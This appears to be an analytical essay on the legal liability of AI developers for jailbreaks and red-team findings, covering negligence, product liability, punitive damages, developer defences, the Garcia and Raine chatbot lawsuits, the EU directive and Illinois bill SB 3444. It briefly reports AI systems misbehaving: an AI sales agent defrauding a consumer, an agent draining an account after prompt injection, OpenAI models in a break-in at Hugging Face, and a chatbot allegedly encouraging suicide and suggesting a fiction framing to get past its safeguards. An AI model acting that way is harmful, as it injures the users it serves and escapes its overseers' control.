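A developer can't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors were no better. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies to AI a 1932 ruling by Judge Learned Hand about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Voluntary standards can also help a court decide what is reasonable, and FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards might come to be used this way.

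Negligence law has a large gap because it mostly covers physical injury and property damage. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company's AI sales agent defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under existing law, the consumer would probably have no negligence claim against the developer. Someone could face the same problem if an agent emptied their bank account after a prompt injection. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

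Causation can also be difficult to prove. A plaintiff who claims that a developer tested too little has to show that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have added a safeguard. This is much easier if a report had already identified the jailbreak the attacker used, because the plaintiff then only has to show that a repair would have stopped the attack. Ramakrishnan adds that courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

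### Product liability

Product liability is a separate set of rules for companies that sell or distribute products. A plaintiff can argue that the product's design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger.

If a plaintiff in California shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. A red team's report is evidence of how likely the harm was. If product managers rejected a more sensitive classifier, as in the earlier power-station example, the rejected version is evidence that a safer design existed. A rival model that resisted the same attack would also be evidence of this.

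In a failure-to-warn claim, the test report shows that the company knew of a danger its customers didn't know about. Plaintiffs often have difficulty proving that a warning would have changed anything, so some courts presume that people would have followed one.

Product liability doesn't cover a model that its developer never sold or distributed, so it would probably not have helped Hugging Face after the break-in by OpenAI's models, for example. Negligence law doesn't require the developer to have sold or distributed the model.

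### Punitive damages and the Ford Pinto

American courts can add punitive damages to the victim's compensation when a defendant showed reckless indifference to other people's rights, which often means that it knew of a substantial risk and consciously disregarded it. A test report showing the weakness could be strong evidence of such disregard if the developer then released the system without explaining why.

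To win punitive damages from a company in California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of misconduct and must connect it to an officer, director or managing agent. The claim can therefore depend heavily on whether the chief executive read a summary that mentioned a jailbreak.

The best-known precedent concerns the Ford Pinto. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in such collisions, and engineers could have made it safer for a few dollars a car. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

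The appeals court in the Pinto case condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits" when the company postponed the car's repairs. Many people associate the case with a Ford memo that compared the $137 million cost of a safety change with benefits of $49.5 million, counting each death as $200,000. But that memo was part of Ford's argument to a regulator, and it covered fuel leaks in rollovers across the whole American auto industry.

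The Hand test requires a company to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, but a developer that does this before releasing a model with a known jailbreak creates a document that a jury may find repellent. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies for having done such an analysis. A developer would probably do better if its analysis counted other people's losses in full and showed what the developer fixed as a result.

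### The developer's defences

A developer will often argue that the attacker or user caused the harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse a defendant for someone else's misuse only if that misuse was unforeseeable. By that standard, a successful red-team attack badly weakens the defence. But foreseeability is flexible, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. The law firm Hogan Lovells says courts may divide similarly over misuse of AI.

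The developer might instead blame the AI system, arguing that it acted on its own. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn that a system's autonomy can shield the people behind it, and suggest that courts treat the system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful those people were. A California law passed in 2025 bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

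Another defence is that nobody knew how to fix the flaw. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with such cases, because a court can't identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing the model can itself be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended its model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed they had taken reasonable precautions.

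Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, but few juries would find a developer careless merely for releasing a model with some unfixable jailbreak. The defence should work fairly well for a developer that used the best available safeguards and limited what a deceived system could do, but it should fail if the attack used a public technique that competitors had already blocked.

A developer may also argue that it warned the deployer. This could be a good defense if the deployer sues, especially if their contract limits liability. It is weaker against an injured stranger, who never agreed to the contract or saw the warning. American courts also generally expect a company to remove a product's dangers if it reasonably can, even if it has warned people about them.

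Finally, the developer can argue that software is a service rather than a product. If it succeeds, this argument would defeat the product liability claims but not the negligence claims. Courts are divided. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated certain features of social media platforms as products. The same year, a state judge there held that the platforms were not products under California law but let the negligence claims continue.

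### Garcia, Raine and the state lawsuits

The main AI cases so far concern chatbots that allegedly harmed vulnerable users. These cases did not involve an attacker, but they raise many of the same questions about testing and safeguards.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Google was also a defendant. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case and treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish what happened. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and four related ones,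 so no jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o, encouraged him. They also allege that it offered to answer questions about suicide if they were for fiction, which would have shown him a way past its safeguards.

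The complaint's claims about testing matter most. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google release by one day. It also alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. If the family can prove this, it would support a claim that OpenAI should have known about the danger. It might also support punitive damages, because Altman allegedly made the decision himself.

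OpenAI denies that it was careless. In its answer to the lawsuit, it maintained that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness and argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. Passing a test is good evidence of care only if the test resembled the way people use the product. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that a test of single questions would miss.

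Ramakrishnan's article covers events up to the summer of 2026. It discusses the complaint and OpenAI's answer but mentions no verdict. Many other families have since made similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California has combined many of the cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI did too little testing, and they note that some guardrails are easy to get around. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In cases like these, an unfavourable test report could damage the developer even if the jailbreak it describes hurt nobody, because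 the report may contradict what the company was telling parents at the time.

All of these remain allegations. The precedents are still thin, and because most tort cases settle, they may stay that way for years.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have to write it into their own law by that date. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

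The new directive treats software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer that still controls a product after the sale can be liable for defects that appear later, including those caused by a missing security update. A developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak in March and hasn't fixed it by June could therefore be liable even if the model met expectations at launch.

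The directive also weakens two of the defences above. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because someone else contributed to the damage, and the directive's recitals mention a third party who exploits a security vulnerability. The manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has excluded this defence. Because the defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, a developer can't use it for a well-known weakness that nobody can fix, or for one that it missed but existing methods would have revealed.

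If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its red team's reports, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut that presumption. American plaintiffs already have wide access to company documents, but this will be a considerable change in many European countries.

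The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, unless the victim uses the property or data only for work. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured when a hacker shuts down a hospital might have a case, but the hospital wouldn't. A leaked address or an emptied bank account doesn't count by itself. It is uncertain how far the directive covers a chatbot's bad advice, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product.

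Victims whose losses fall outside the directive must rely on other laws, such as national rules on negligence. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* recounts.

### Does liability reward not looking?

A company may prefer not to have a test report that could help someone win a lawsuit against it. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that AI companies might avoid investigating or documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In the 1990s, lawyers had made similar arguments about toxic chemicals.

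Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted the 2024 warning this August as a possible reason developers leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They have no direct evidence that fear of lawsuits kept any particular developer from replying, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that fear from disorganisation in a safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results that a plaintiff could use against them, so fear of liability doesn't stop all testing. It might still affect how hard a company looks for weaknesses and what its employees write down.

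Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious weakness. If present, the weakness has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.01 × $500 million, or $1 million. A test that is certain to find the weakness costs $200,000, and a complete repair costs $3 million. Testing the model, and repairing it if the test finds the weakness, costs an average of $200,000 + 0.2 × $3 million, or $800,000. This is less than the expected harm, so the developer ought to test.

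But a developer that cares only about money compares the $800,000 with what it expects to pay in court. If it doesn't test, and courts hold it liable half the time, it expects to pay $500,000. Testing is cheaper only if courts would hold a developer that didn't test liable more than 80% of the time.

People often reply, correctly, that negligence law already covers what a company should have known. A court can find that a careful developer would have run the test, so ignorance is no defence. But this may not bring the figure up to 80%, because the plaintiff has to show what a test that was never run would have found. Punitive damages are also harder to win against a company that didn't know, unless it deliberately avoided finding out.

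Legislatures could give developers a stronger financial reason to look for weaknesses. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone and had not taken reasonable measures to discover such incidents, or had not employed independent evaluators. If damages were doubled in these cases, testing would save the developer money in the example if courts held developers that had not tested liable more than 40% of the time. He also suggests penalizing a developer after a catastrophe if it lacked a safeguard that a comparable company was using. This would give companies a reason to learn from each other's safeguards.

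Another possibility is to protect the records from use in court, as American law does in some other fields. For example, a 2005 federal law largely keeps out of court the reports of medical errors that hospitals make to safety organisations. This should make employees more candid, but it could also deprive plaintiffs of their best evidence, and a company that ignored its red team would benefit most. A narrower rule might protect engineers' opinions about what went wrong, but not the test results or the decision to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that the law could treat investigation and documentation as evidence of care. That seems better, as long as a developer that finds a serious weakness and does nothing gets no credit for finding it.

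Strict liability would also make a developer's knowledge less important, because the developer would pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Knowledge could still lead to punitive damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues considered strict liability for certain risks, but Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote their article, now doubts that it would help much. Developers would have more reason to avoid evidence that their models cause harm, and might even prefer to release a model's weights, because victims would then struggle to prove which model an attacker had used.

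Strict liability also works poorly when a disaster would bankrupt the company. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last three columns follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Expected payment by the developer | Developer's total |
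|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are easily worth their cost to society. But under strict liability the developer would choose the basic ones, because it can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better because a careful developer can avoid liability. That is true if a jury would accept the advanced measures as reasonable, because the developer would then pay $50 million in total instead of $60 million. If the jury would accept only the comprehensive measures, the developer would still choose the basic ones and risk being held liable.

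The most reliable solution is probably to require testing before release, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable models, so that a company can't lawfully skip tests to avoid learning about weaknesses. Ramakrishnan also concludes that such rules are needed alongside liability. Even then, a company that fears the result could make the tests less likely to find weaknesses by hiring a weak red team and giving it only three days.

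### Safe harbours and Illinois bill SB 3444

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. In principle, this could solve the problem of ignorance by rewarding developers that test properly. *Catastrophic Liability* discusses a milder version that would cap damages for certified companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues are cautious about safe harbours because a protected company has less reason to do more than the conditions require, and safety practices might stop improving while AI safety is still poorly understood.

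State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill would create a safe harbour protecting developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

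To qualify for the protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI had already signed.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI later withdrew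 its support for SB 3444 after public criticism.

It is reasonable to argue for limiting liability, because one lawsuit could bankrupt a developer whose models benefit millions of people, and judges and juries may struggle to assess its safeguards. But when Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957, it also required them to carry insurance to compensate victims. SB 3444 does not require developers to carry insurance.

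Two law professors who spoke to Munis strongly criticized the bill. Anat Lior thought it set a very low standard for developers, because the law often holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

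The bill would also have given developers more reason not to look for weaknesses. A developer that released a model knowing about a universal jailbreak for nerve agents might well be reckless and so lose its protection, while one that had never looked for the jailbreak would probably be only negligent and keep it. The bill requires the protocol to describe the developer's testing, but sets no minimum. It also waives the publication requirements if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated.

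Another odd result of the threshold is that a careless developer could face ordinary lawsuits if its model helped someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, but the bill would protect the developer if the weapon killed 100.

A better safe harbour would depend on what the developer had done about its test results. It might require independent red-teaming, confidential reports of serious findings to a regulator, and a retest by the people who found the weakness. In return, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless a plaintiff proved otherwise. A developer that hid a finding would lose the presumption.

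SB 3444 went to an Illinois Senate panel on AI and social media on 18 February (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. In May, the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). An auditor who asks to see a developer's jailbreak tests will find out if there are none.
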